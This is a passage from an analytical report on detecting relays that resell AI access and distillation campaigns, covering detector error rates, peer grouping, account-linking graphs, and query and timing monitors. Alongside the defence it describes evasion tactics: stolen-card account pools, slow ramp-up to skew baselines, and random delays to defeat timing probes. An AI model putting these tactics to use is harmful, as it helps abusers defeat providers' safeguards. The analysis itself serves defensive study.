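Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, followed 314,970 users of another platform from April 2025 to April 2026. The users sent 6.12 billion requests, an average of about 19,000 each, but most sent few and a small number sent very many. The researchers suggest that the heaviest users who also used many different models may be automated applications, proxy services, agents or model routers (programs that choose a model for each request). The researchers had the time, length and model of every request but not its text, and could not tell which of these a given user was.

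Prompt length varies just as widely. On that platform, prompts ranged from about 100 to about 100,000 tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that the average prompt sent through OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, mostly because of programming. Coding requests routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens.

Some customers send requests at a steady rate and others in bursts. A common measure of burstiness is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. Requests that arrive independently at a constant average rate give a value of 1, and clustered requests give a higher one. Requests to Alibaba's largest general model were bursty for two days and steady later in the same week, whereas requests to a role-playing model were steady for the whole day that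 Xiang and colleagues examined. They think this is partly because people chat with the role-playing model, while programs submit batches of requests to the general one. If so, a relay whose customers type their own questions would produce steady traffic, much like a popular chatbot. A provider could not then use burstiness to tell the two apart, though it could help distinguish people from batch jobs.

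Short gaps between calls helped Hagos find SIMboxes, but short gaps between requests are normal in AI use. When a user in the year-long study sent several requests to the same model, about half of them arrived within a tenth of a second of the one before. Most of that platform's users also reused little of their earlier text, so a provider that treated low cache reuse as a sign of a badly run relay would flag many ordinary customers.

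The evidence on hours of use is mixed. Alibaba's traffic rose in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. But *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no marked daily cycle in the number of requests on a marketplace with customers around the world. An app with users around the world could be just as busy at night.

Unusual features can also occur together in legitimate accounts. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links work on nights and weekends to better-paid occupations, possibly because workers such as programmers and marketing managers are more likely to work outside normal hours. Conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations also use more tokens. If the same people account for both patterns, a detector gains less from combining heavy use with night use than it would from combining two independent signs.

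None of these studies removed relays from the data, so relays may account for some of the variety. The customers of Alibaba or OpenRouter may also differ from those who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has published figures on tasks, but few on how much individual accounts differ. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) attributes only 32% of business API traffic to the ten most common tasks. In an earlier report in that series, it classed 77% of business API use as automated, compared with about half of use on its website.

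### Customers who resemble relays

Authorised intermediaries and apps with many end users most closely resemble resold access, because they forward strangers' requests just as a relay does. OpenRouter serves millions of developers and end users, and more than half of its use comes from outside the United States. Aubakirova and colleagues had to estimate its customers' locations from billing addresses, and they warn that a company's account may combine staff in several regions under one address. A mismatch between the billing country and the users' apparent location is therefore routine for international companies.

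A customer who runs a model router also resembles a relay. SecureWorld lists frequent switching between models as a warning sign, but Nixon and colleagues describe a heavy user who spent most of a month on a few models and then briefly tried many others. They consider this pattern plausible for someone with a router.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, points out that employees who use a company VPN may share one internet address. If 300 programmers at a firm each have a subscription, the provider may see 300 accounts at one address. A relay with an account pool might produce the same pattern.

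Internet providers create the same pattern when they have too few addresses and put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users* found that websites using Cloudflare limited requests from these shared addresses three times as often as requests from other addresses. Yet bots sent a smaller share of the traffic from shared addresses on average (7%, compared with 13.1%). Address sharing is especially common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, so customers there would face more than their share of false alarms.

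Giotsas and Fayed also have a result that favours detection. Their classifier sorted addresses into those with one subscriber, those that an internet company shares among its customers, and those of VPNs and proxies. It was 98% accurate, and the diversity of the traffic was an important clue. Software can evidently detect that many people are using one identifier, and even distinguish between kinds of sharing. But the researchers had well over a million labelled addresses. Their most useful evidence came from neighbouring addresses, which tend to have the same owner and purpose, whereas an AI account considered alone has no neighbours to compare.

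**Overnight agents** make some of the most enthusiastic subscribers look like resellers. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it said that some customers ran its coding program, Claude Code, around the clock. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, which mentions one user who consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan. If that was $20,000 in one month, the user received usage worth 100 times what they paid, compared with seven times for the relay's account in the earlier invented example.

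Anthropic called such uses remarkable and said it wanted to enable them. But it also blamed account sharing and reselling for slowing the service, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits devs call foul*. The heaviest subscribers evidently include both enthusiasts and resellers, and Anthropic has not published how many of each.

In January 2026, a false alarm got some programmers banned for using outside coding tools, such as OpenCode, that present themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code so that they can run on a flat-price subscription. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that Anthropic had tightened its checks for this disguise, and its abuse filters banned the accounts automatically. An employee acknowledged the error and explained that the outside tools produce unusual traffic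 and lack the usage reports that the official program sends back. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) reports that Anthropic later lifted all the bans it knew of from this incident.

The case is an imperfect measure of false alarms, because the outside tools did break Anthropic's terms and the company has not said how many accounts it banned. But a programmer who prefers another tool is not a reseller, even though that tool's mislabelled requests can look like requests altered by a relay.

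**Batch jobs** can make an account go suddenly from no requests to a very large number. According to *Shift Parallelism* (2025), people and agents usually send one or a few requests at a time, while batch jobs send thousands to millions at once. A shop that wants to sort ten years of customer reviews might open an account, send two million requests in a day and never return. Its account would match the joint advisory's description of a new account that immediately runs at its maximum.

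**Evaluation runs** are more likely to look like distillation than like ordinary resale. A researcher testing a model's arithmetic may send it 1,000 questions from one template, ten times each, under each of three settings. That makes 30,000 similar requests. Anthropic describes distillation as repetitive traffic focused on particular abilities, so the distinction depends on what the researcher does with the answers, which the provider cannot see. Even a known purpose may not settle whether the use is legitimate. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in August 2025. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had been comparing its models with Claude and testing Claude's responses on safety.

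### What a wider spread does to a detector

A detector typically turns an account's features into a score, with higher scores for accounts that look more like relays. The number of relays it can find depends on the average scores of relays and legitimate accounts, and on the spread of the legitimate scores, which is measured by their standard deviation. In a bell curve, about two thirds of scores are within one standard deviation of the average.

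On an invented scale, legitimate accounts average 0 and relays average 6, and the relays have a standard deviation of 1. If the legitimate accounts also have a standard deviation of 1, a provider that flags every account above 3.7 finds 99% of the relays and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 legitimate accounts.

If the legitimate accounts' scores have a standard deviation of 3 instead, many more of those accounts have high scores. To keep the false positive rate at 0.01%, the provider has to raise the threshold to 11.2. Almost no relay scores that high, so the detector finds almost none, even though the relays have not changed.

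The general formulas are:

threshold = z × s

recall = Φ(6 − z × s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the legitimate accounts, and z sets the false positive rate (3.72 for 0.01%, 2.33 for 1%). Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) below x. If s is 3 and the false positive rate is 1%, recall is Φ(6 − 2.33 × 3) = Φ(−0.98), or about 16%.

| Standard deviation of legitimate accounts | False positive rate | Threshold | Relays found |
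|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 3.7 | 99% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 11.2 | Almost none |
| 3 | 1% | 7.0 | 16% |
| 3 | 6% | 4.7 | 91% |

To match the 91% recall of the American SIMbox detector, this provider would have to accept a false positive rate of 6%, 600 times the American detector's rate.

Legitimate accounts vary more on some features than on others. Requests per day vary enormously among them, while the number of different user names on a personal subscription probably varies little. A provider can therefore improve its detector by choosing features on which legitimate customers resemble one another. A more elaborate classifier does not help if relays and legitimate customers overlap on every feature it receives.

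A bell curve may also underestimate false alarms. Xiang and colleagues found that extreme prompt lengths are far more common than a bell curve predicts. If account scores behave similarly, more legitimate accounts will exceed any high threshold than the formula predicts.

Even a small group of lookalikes can cause many false alarms. Suppose that 99% of legitimate accounts follow the narrow curve, with a standard deviation of 1, but the other 1%, such as app companies, follow the same curve as relays. At a threshold of 3.7, the detector finds 99% of relays but also flags 99% of the lookalikes, which raises the false positive rate from 0.01% to about 1%. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because the detector then misses relays at the same rate as it stops flagging lookalikes.

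### The same error rates among two million accounts

An invented AI provider has 2 million accounts, and 10,000 of them belong to relays, a base rate of 0.5%. Its detector has a recall of 91%, so it flags 9,100 relay accounts. The number of legitimate accounts it flags depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Relay accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
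| 0.01% | 9,100 | 199 | 98% |
| 1% | 9,100 | 19,900 | 31% |
| 5% | 9,100 | 99,500 | 8% |

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, nearly every flagged account belongs to a relay. At 1%, more than two thirds of the flagged accounts are legitimate. At 5%, there are about 11 false alarms for every relay account the detector finds.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer systems. He concluded that, because break-ins are rare compared with normal activity, the false alarm rate limits the software's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

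A false positive rate of 5% is plausible for a crude rule. Anthropic expected its 2025 weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. If a provider flagged everyone who reached such a limit as a suspected reseller, its false positive rate could be up to about 5%, depending on how many of them really were reselling.

The table also overstates the detector's performance because it assumes 91% recall in every row. With the wide spread of legitimate accounts, recall is only 16% at a false positive rate of 1%. The provider would then flag about 1,600 relay accounts and 19,900 legitimate ones, for a precision of 8% instead of 31%.

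No AI provider has published a false positive rate for relay detection. The closest public figures are on appeals. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The overturned bans equal 3% of the appeals and about 0.1% of all bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, and some wrongly banned users will have opened a new account or gone to a competitor instead of appealing. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of legitimate accounts that Anthropic checked.

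### Comparing accounts of the same kind

If scores vary widely because the accounts belong to different kinds of customer, a provider can sort the accounts into peer groups and look for those that are unusual within their group.

Suppose people who mainly chat average 0 on the invented scale, programmers who run agents average 3, and app companies average 6. Each group has a standard deviation of 1, and relays still average 6. The provider sets a separate threshold for each group to flag 0.01% of that group's legitimate accounts.

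| Group the relay's account is in | Threshold | Chance of flagging the relay's account |
|---|---|---|
| People who mainly chat | 3.7 | 99% |
| Programmers who run agents | 6.7 | 24% |
| App companies | 9.7 | 0.01% |

The comparison works as well as the phone companies' method among people who mainly chat, but among app companies it is no more likely to flag a relay's account than a legitimate one. A relay operator who can choose a group therefore has an incentive to register as an app company, describe the product as a general-purpose assistant and pay by the token.

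A relay that registers this way gives up the flat price that makes a divided subscription profitable, so it can no longer sell cheap access unless it has a stolen card, free credits or some other source of income. Peer groups may therefore push relays out of subscriptions even if they do not expose relays on the API. That would be enough for a provider mainly concerned with computing costs, but not for one that wants to enforce a regional ban.

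The provider could instead group accounts by how they behave, so that customers cannot choose their group by filling in a form. But a relay behaves like an app with many users, so the software would probably group them together. Kouam and colleagues used this kind of grouping to measure how well SIMbox cards blended in with ordinary subscribers. A relay on an API account may blend in even if its operator does nothing to disguise it.

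Thresholds are also hard to set for small groups. To estimate a threshold that only one legitimate account in 10,000 exceeds, a provider needs data from tens of thousands of accounts of the same kind. It will not have that many video-game studios or hospital chains. Merging them into a larger group brings back the variety that grouping was meant to remove.

Very large customers are easier to handle because there are few of them. Someone at Alibaba could find out what each of the 29 busiest clients of that small model does. Mid-sized accounts are harder because they send more prompts than one person could type, and there are too many of these accounts for staff to know each one.

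A relay can also spread its accounts over several peer groups. Anthropic reports that Moonshot reached Claude through hundreds of fraudulent accounts of various types, and that the variety made them harder to recognise as one campaign. Within each group, a detector would have only a few of the relay's accounts to analyse.

### Scoring subscriptions separately

The simplest form of peer comparison separates subscriptions from API accounts, which the provider can already tell apart. This removes app companies, most batch jobs and most authorised intermediaries from the subscription group, and makes the number of people behind an account meaningful again.

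This detector will miss every relay on an API account. If 6,000 of the 10,000 relay accounts are subscriptions and the detector finds 91% of those, it finds 5,460, or 55% of all relay accounts.

Usage has become more varied even among subscribers as agents have spread. Anthropic's June report found that when people write a blog post with Claude, the person and the model go back and forth 13 times in the median chat, while in the median Claude Code session the person writes one prompt and the program does the rest. A detector trained on subscribers' chats would flag that Claude Code session as unusual, so a provider may need separate groups for chat and coding subscribers, with people who use both belonging to both groups.

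Usage limits reduce the variety more directly. Under a weekly limit, no subscriber or relay can use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This protects the provider's budget without any detection, but it also makes volume less useful as a signal, since enthusiasts and relays both stop at the same limit.

### Comparing an account with its own past

Phone companies have long compared customers with their own earlier behaviour. In 1997, Fawcett and Provost described a system that profiled each mobile customer's typical calls to find cloned phones, which let a criminal make calls on someone else's account. They call this superimposition fraud, because the criminal's use is added to the customer's own. Resale through a stolen API key fits this definition well, because the relay adds its customers' requests to the owner's. Fawcett and Provost explain that profiling works if legitimate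 users behave fairly regularly and differently from the fraudsters.

Alibaba's records suggest that large customers' usage is regular enough for a provider to look for changes in it. Xiang and colleagues found that the busiest clients changed little over 48 hours except in how many requests they sent. A provider could therefore pay more attention to changes in prompt length or burstiness than to changes in volume. But two days is a short test, and the researchers show detailed results for only four of the small model's clients.

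Normal use changes a great deal over longer periods. In the study by Nixon and colleagues, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than one hundred within a year, and newer models overtook the most popular ones. Programming grew from about 11% of the tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. A single customer's use may change as much in one afternoon when they switch from chat to a coding agent.

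Sudden changes of model are not reliable evidence either. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Aubakirova and colleagues found that customers in general adopt good new models quickly, and that some models gain a significant share of use within weeks. MiniMax switched unusually fast, but programmers who try a new model on the day it comes out do too.

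The provider has to keep updating each account's profile to allow for such changes, and a relay can exploit this by adding customers gradually. If the detector tolerates growth of up to 50% a week, an account can go from one customer to 28 in nine weeks without an alarm. The delay is a serious drawback for a relay that expects to lose its accounts within days, but much less of a problem if its accounts usually last a year.

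This method cannot find a relay that has used an account for resale since the day the account opened. The account's past use is just as suspicious as its present use, so there is no change to detect.

### Exempting known intermediaries

Phone companies keep lists of known network probes so that their detectors ignore them. A similar list could improve the precision of an AI provider's detector. In the invented case where 1% of legitimate accounts look exactly like relays, the provider with 2 million accounts has 19,900 lookalikes, and its precision is about 33%. If it identifies and exempts 90% of the lookalikes, 1,990 remain, and precision rises to about 82%.

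To get there, the provider has to vet almost 18,000 companies and keep checking them, since a company can change its business or sell its account. Small and new firms are the hardest to vet because they have few public records. They are also more likely than well-known companies to be missing from the list and to be falsely flagged.

Any special treatment also attracts relays. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it has strengthened verification for all three. An exemption for app companies would be at least as attractive, because the detector would no longer examine a relay that obtained one.

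A genuine intermediary, such as an aggregator, can also have a relay among its customers, so a provider that exempts the aggregator completely exempts the relay too. A safer exemption would stop the automatic alarm but keep a separate check on whether the traffic fits the business the provider approved. That check works for a furniture shop's chatbot, but almost any traffic would fit an aggregator's approved business, which is to pass on requests of every kind.

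### Using scores to choose cases for review

The provider can also treat a high score as a reason to review an account rather than as proof of resale, so that a false alarm uses only staff time.

With the wide spread of legitimate accounts, about 199 of them score above 11.2, but almost no relays do. The highest scores belong to the most unusual legitimate customers, so a reviewer who worked down from the top would go through many false alarms before finding a relay.

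It is better to rank accounts by the probability that they belong to relays. On the invented scale, that probability peaks at a score of about 6.75, which is common among relays and fairly rare among legitimate accounts. Even there, only about one account in eight belongs to a relay, though that is 25 times the rate of one in 200 expected from choosing accounts at random.

To catch 91% of the relays this way, the provider would have to review about 129,000 accounts. At 20 minutes each, that would take 43,000 hours, or a year's work for about 21 people, and relays would open new accounts in the meantime. A smaller team could review only the most probable cases, but it would miss most relays.

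Reviewers also need evidence beyond the records that produced the score. If an account stands out because it sends varied prompts at all hours, they cannot tell from those records whether it belongs to a relay or to a popular app.

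## Spreading traffic over many accounts, and linking them again

A relay can use more accounts and send less traffic through each, just as a SIMbox owner can add SIM cards. Premise 4 of the analogy is that this disguise costs the relay more than the relay gains from it. Whether that is true depends mostly on what an account costs.

### The break-even point

At the usual Chinese price of 1 yuan, or about $0.14, per dollar of official usage, a relay can work out how much usage each account has to carry:

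break-even usage = cost of the account ÷ income per dollar of usage

For a $200 monthly subscription, this gives the $1,400 calculated earlier. An account that imitates a light user and carries only $50 of usage brings in about $7, so the relay loses $193. To break even at that volume, it would have to charge $4 per dollar of usage, four times the provider's price. By contrast, the $2 SIM card in the earlier SIMbox example pays for itself after two diverted calls.

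But a relay can imitate a heavy user instead. The programmer with overnight agents in the earlier example used $468 worth in a week, or about $2,000 a month. A relay account with the same monthly usage would bring in $286, for a profit of $86. The break-even point therefore makes it unprofitable to imitate only light users, and heavy users are the hardest customers to distinguish from relays.

If the provider closes the subscription after six days and gives no refund, the relay has to sell $233 of usage a day instead of $47 to break even, which makes the account more conspicuous.

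All of this assumes that the relay pays for its accounts, but Qian reports that accounts opened with stolen cards cost it almost nothing. The table compares four kinds of account, and its costs for the free-credit and stolen-card accounts are invented.

| Account | Cost to the relay | Usage needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription | $200 | $1,400 |
| New account with $5 of free credit | $0.50 | $3.50 |
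| Account opened with a stolen card | $5 | $35 |
| API account at list price | $1 per dollar of usage | Cannot break even |

Imitating a light user in the same way makes a profit of about $2 on a stolen-card account. The relay can keep usage low on every account and buy as many as it needs, so premise 4 fails for stolen-card accounts.

It also fails for a company that wants the model's answers as training data. Such a company does not need to recover its costs by reselling access, so it can spread its requests over as many accounts as its budget allows.

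### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Anthropic published the best-documented case of spreading in February 2026. It attributed over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged under 700 exchanges, far fewer than the 12,000 requests that the lone programmer in the earlier example sent in one week.

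The average hides large differences. Moonshot sent over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, which is more than 3,400 per account even if there were almost a thousand. The other extreme is the proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts, which mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic does not say what share of the network's traffic was distillation.

The table separates the usage patterns that Anthropic describes from its other evidence.

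| Campaign | Exchanges | Usage pattern | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and identical patterns across accounts; prompts asking for the reasoning behind a finished answer | Shared payment methods; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Concentration on tool use, coding and data analysis; later, attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning | Request metadata that matched the profiles of senior staff |
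| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Concentration on coding agents; a switch of nearly half the traffic to a new model within 24 hours | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

Anthropic also had the internet addresses and partners' reports mentioned earlier.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with under 1% of the exchanges, yet it showed the clearest signs that its accounts were linked. Moonshot used many types of account, and Anthropic reports no synchronised traffic among them. Usage patterns gave Anthropic reason to think someone was extracting the model's abilities, but it relied mainly on metadata and infrastructure to identify who.

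Anthropic is describing its own competitors here, in a post that also argues for export controls, and it published no logs that an outsider could check. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a sceptical public reaction, much of it about Anthropic's own use of other people's work as training data. Such criticism concerns whether Anthropic deserves sympathy and has little bearing on whether the accounts existed. The article quotes no reply from the three companies.

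Others have made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that OpenAI blamed Chinese companies for distilling its models, and that a White House memo of April 2026 described the use of proxy accounts to evade detection. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI named all three companies in their advisory. These sources may not be independent, because Anthropic shares its technical evidence with the authorities. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers disputed a related claim, pointing to a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled an American model to make Kimi K3.

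### Linking accounts with a graph

A provider can look for pools of accounts by building a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share something, such as a payment card, an internet address, a rhythm of requests or a prompt template. A cluster of joined accounts may be a pool even if each account looks ordinary on its own. For example, Anthropic linked the relay behind the orthopoxvirus grant application to an account farm it had already banned, because both used the same proxies.

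Some shared traits are much better evidence than others. One simple way to weight a line is by how rare the trait is:

weight = log₁₀(all accounts ÷ accounts with the trait)

In this invented example, a provider with 2 million accounts examines six of them, P to U.

| Pair | Shared trait | Accounts with the trait | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Payment card | 2 | 6 |
| Q and R | Residential proxy address | 20 | 5 |
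| R and S | Long, unusual prompt template | 200 | 4 |
| S and T | Popular coding tool | 200,000 | 1 |
| T and U | Company VPN | 2,000 | 3 |

If the provider keeps only lines with a weight of at least 3.5, it gets one group of P, Q, R and S. If it lowers the limit to 3, it also joins T and U, who are colleagues. At a limit of 1, all six accounts form a single group with the other users of the coding tool, which puts P and U in the same suspected pool although they have nothing in common.

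Even the group of four may contain an innocent customer. If Q belongs to a relay that pays with a stolen card, P may belong to the card's real owner, and the heaviest line in the graph would then connect a fraudster's account to the victim's.

Adding up the weights of several shared traits can also mislead, because it counts each trait as separate evidence even when they all have the same cause. For example, two people who use the same tool may send the same default instructions and version name, and may reach the provider through the same cloud service.

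Even a small error rate produces many false links because there are so many possible pairs of accounts. Two million accounts form about 2 trillion pairs. If the provider wrongly links one pair in a million, it creates 2 million false links, an average of two per account. If those links fall at random, they connect about 80% of all accounts into one group. At one error per billion pairs, there are only about 2,000 false links, and nearly all of them form groups of just two accounts. The error rate per pair therefore has to be far lower than what an ordinary account-level detector achieves.

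Linking also makes it more expensive to spread traffic over cheap accounts, because a relay needs a different phone number, payment card and proxy for each account to keep them separate in the graph. Suppose these cost $6 per account. An account with $5 of free credit brings in only about 71 cents, so the relay would lose money by giving it a separate identity. It has to reuse numbers, cards or proxies, which the provider may notice. A stolen-card account that carries $500 of usage before it closes brings in $71, far more than the $6. Linking is therefore a better defence against bulk registration for free credits than against stolen cards with high limits.

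### Linking accounts by what they ask

A relay or distiller can pay for separate cards and addresses, and the provider then has to compare the requests themselves. One request is rarely enough to identify either. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes a single distillation query as indistinguishable from a legitimate one, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that a distiller can evade monitoring of individual accounts by splitting its queries across many accounts.

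*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a provider could find such a group from its queries alone. Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and treated each IP address as one account. Khilar then replaced 50 of these accounts with accounts run by a simulated distiller, each sending as many queries as a typical user.

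The monitor converts every query into numbers that represent its topic and builds a profile of each account. It then looks for a group of accounts whose profiles differ from the previous month's traffic in the same way. It raises an alarm if this group is more unusual than almost any group in earlier weeks.

Khilar tested the finished monitor on 17 weeks of data not used to design it. The monitor caught simple campaigns, which sent questions from public data sets, in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When the distiller added natural prompts to every account's traffic, one version of the monitor still caught the distiller in 50–96% of weeks. Single-account monitors had caught almost nothing in the earlier development tests.

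In those development tests, 94–100% of the accounts in a flagged group belonged to the distiller, so linking accounts by content gave the provider a reliable start to an investigation. However, the group contained only 12–31% of the distiller's accounts.

Ordinary users also act in groups, which limits this method. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework problems before a deadline. Khilar concludes that the monitor can detect a distiller's accounts only when, as a group, they look stranger than any such group of ordinary users in the same week. Khilar also simulated legitimate customers who tested a model on a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts. The monitor raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation.

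The distiller's accounts were also unusually easy to find because they made up 14–50% of the accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns while keeping false alarms rare. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. A distiller can also increase its traffic slowly during the weeks the monitor uses to define normal behaviour. This sharply reduced detection by every method tested.

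Khilar's results give some support to premise 4 in the case of distillation. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign and measured how much it improved at maths. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an undisguised campaign did, so disguise made the data less useful to the distiller. A relay that forwards real customers' requests doesn't face this trade-off, because its prompts are already natural.

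### Linking accounts by timing

A relay or distiller with several accounts needs software to choose which account sends each request. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) examined whether a provider could recognise this software using only the times when each request arrives and when its answer ends.

Suppose that eight programs share 40 accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends the next request through another account. At most eight accounts are busy at any moment, and when one becomes idle another soon becomes busy. With 40 unrelated customers, the number of busy accounts would rise and fall much more. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

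R = variance of the pool's total running requests ÷ sum of the variances for each account

Unrelated accounts give a ratio of about 1. If each of the eight programs is busy 80% of the time and chooses accounts at random, R is (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8/40), or about 0.2.

The provider can use the same idea to extend a list of known accounts. In a live test with 742 accounts, Khilar gave the detector a fifth of each pool's accounts and had it rank all the other accounts after 20 minutes. For pools that chose accounts at random, an account from the pool ranked above an unrelated one 92–95% of the time. For pools that rotated through their accounts in a fixed order, the figure was 72%. In an earlier run, the ranking did no better than chance for pools of agents that kept one account for a whole task.

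These rankings would be much less useful on a large service. At 95%, an average of 5% of unrelated accounts rank above a member of the pool, which is about 35 accounts out of 700 but 100,000 out of 2 million. A provider would have to combine timing with payment records or other evidence to get a list short enough to act on.

The detector was most accurate when extending the pool of a simulated legitimate company that split its work among ten of its own accounts. It ranked every account in that pool above nearly every unrelated one. Timing can link accounts that share software, but companies share software among accounts for the same practical reasons as relays do.

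Khilar also applied the method to three hours of traffic from Chutes, a service that runs AI models, and found two groups, one of 46 accounts and one of 56, in which each account made almost the same number of requests. The classifier labelled both groups as relays that send requests to each account in turn, though Khilar found one group only in a search added after seeing the first results. A search for simulated rotating pools, without any known accounts to start from, failed on this traffic.

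A relay can avoid leaving these patterns. If it gives each customer a fixed account, the records look like those of separate customers. If it forwards requests immediately and chooses accounts at random, the timing of independent customers' requests does not link the accounts either. A well-run relay already keeps each conversation on one account to reuse cached text.

The provider can also run an experiment. For each request from a suspected account, it secretly chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to delay the end of the answer by a fraction of a second. If another account's next request tends to arrive late after delayed answers but not after the others, the same program probably controls both accounts. In Khilar's tests, a delay of 150 milliseconds made customers wait an extra 76 milliseconds per answer on average. A distiller could hide the effect from a 36-minute test by adding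 random waits of up to two seconds.

### One buyer's campaign or a relay's customers

Accounts used for distillation and accounts used for resale need to be linked in different ways. A buyer who wants training data sends many versions of the same task, so its accounts send similar content. A relay's accounts share an owner and some equipment, but the people who use them may have no connection to one another.

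Suppose a buyer sends 100,000 versions of one template through 1,000 relay accounts. Each account sends only 100 of them, mixed with 900 ordinary requests. A detector that examines one account at a time may overlook the template, but one that compares accounts has 100,000 nearly identical requests to find. If the relay instead serves 1,000 programmers who each send 100 requests about their own work, the accounts and volume are the same, but the requests no longer share a template.

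Alibaba's requests were clearly repetitive. According to Anthropic, each one included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot's secret forwarding of its own customers' requests was much closer to ordinary resale, because the requests came from real people working on unrelated tasks.

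Qian makes a similar point about Clio, Anthropic's system for finding patterns across conversations. Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. But a harmful inquiry is far harder to see when someone divides it into innocent-looking parts and spreads them over several accounts.

For requests that match those of ordinary users, Khilar shows that no detector based on queries can do well. If ordinary groups with the same behaviour appear in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then:

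highest possible detection rate = α ÷ π

If such groups appear in half of all weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of all weeks, it can catch the relay in at most 2% of weeks. A better classifier using the same features cannot raise this limit. The provider would have to find another feature that distinguishes the relay's customers from ordinary users.

Progress against distillation is therefore weak evidence of progress against resale. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Khilar quotes Anthropic's false positive rate of below 0.1% for its distillation classifiers. Neither figure measures how many relays with ordinary customers remain. The reduction may also partly reflect changes that make Claude's answers less useful for training, which would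 reduce distillation without identifying any accounts.

Distillation can still lead a provider to a relay. Once a template has exposed some accounts, the provider can use them to find others. When Khilar gave the query monitor 30% of a distiller's accounts, it recovered 96–100% of the total, although Khilar also supplied the size of the campaign and chose the thresholds on the test data. This search finds the same buyer's other accounts. To find the relay's remaining accounts, which may carry only programmers' requests, the provider has to follow payments, proxies or timing.

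Closing one of a relay's accounts may also help the provider link it to others. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A relay that loses an account has to move its customers too, and they take their work with them. Suppose a closed account had carried 41 software projects for 28 customers, and 35 of those projects appear together on a new account the next day. The two accounts almost certainly belong to the same relay, because one person changing accounts would not bring so many strangers' projects. But the relay could send each of the 28 customers to a different account, and each move would then look like one programmer opening a new subscription.

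## Evidence from outside the usage records

Premise 5 of the analogy is that enough confirmed examples exist to train and check a detector. Phone companies often get theirs from test calls, and an AI provider can similarly get examples by buying access from a relay.

### Test calls

A test call from abroad exposes a SIMbox card if it arrives from a local mobile number. *Bypass Fraud Detection* (Ighneiwa and Mohamed, 2017), a study with a Libyan mobile operator, states that this method has no false positives. An ordinary subscriber's phone does not pass on strangers' calls from abroad.

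The method can easily miss a SIMbox, though. Calls enter a country by many routes, and a dishonest carrier may divert only some of the calls on each. If the carrier diverts 10% of the calls on one route, the operator needs 22 test calls on that route for a 90% chance of finding a single card. Each test call costs money, so CSG's *Illegal Bypass Detection with Auto Blocking*, a brochure for a commercial service, stresses finding many SIMbox numbers per test call.

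According to Ighneiwa and Mohamed, SIMbox owners look for test calls by studying the traffic arriving at their equipment and picking out calls that don't seem to come from real subscribers. They can then block a suspected test call or send it by a legitimate route, in which case the operator sees a foreign number and may conclude that nobody is diverting calls.

Some SIMboxes never receive test calls. *Boxed Out* (Reaves, Shernan and colleagues, 2015) points out that test calling works only if the SIMbox owner sells cheap routes to other phone companies, because a test call may then take one of those routes. Other owners sell calling cards directly to the public, and only calls made with those cards reach their SIMboxes. An operator could buy the cards and make test calls with them, but it would have to find the sellers first.

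### Sacrificed SIM cards

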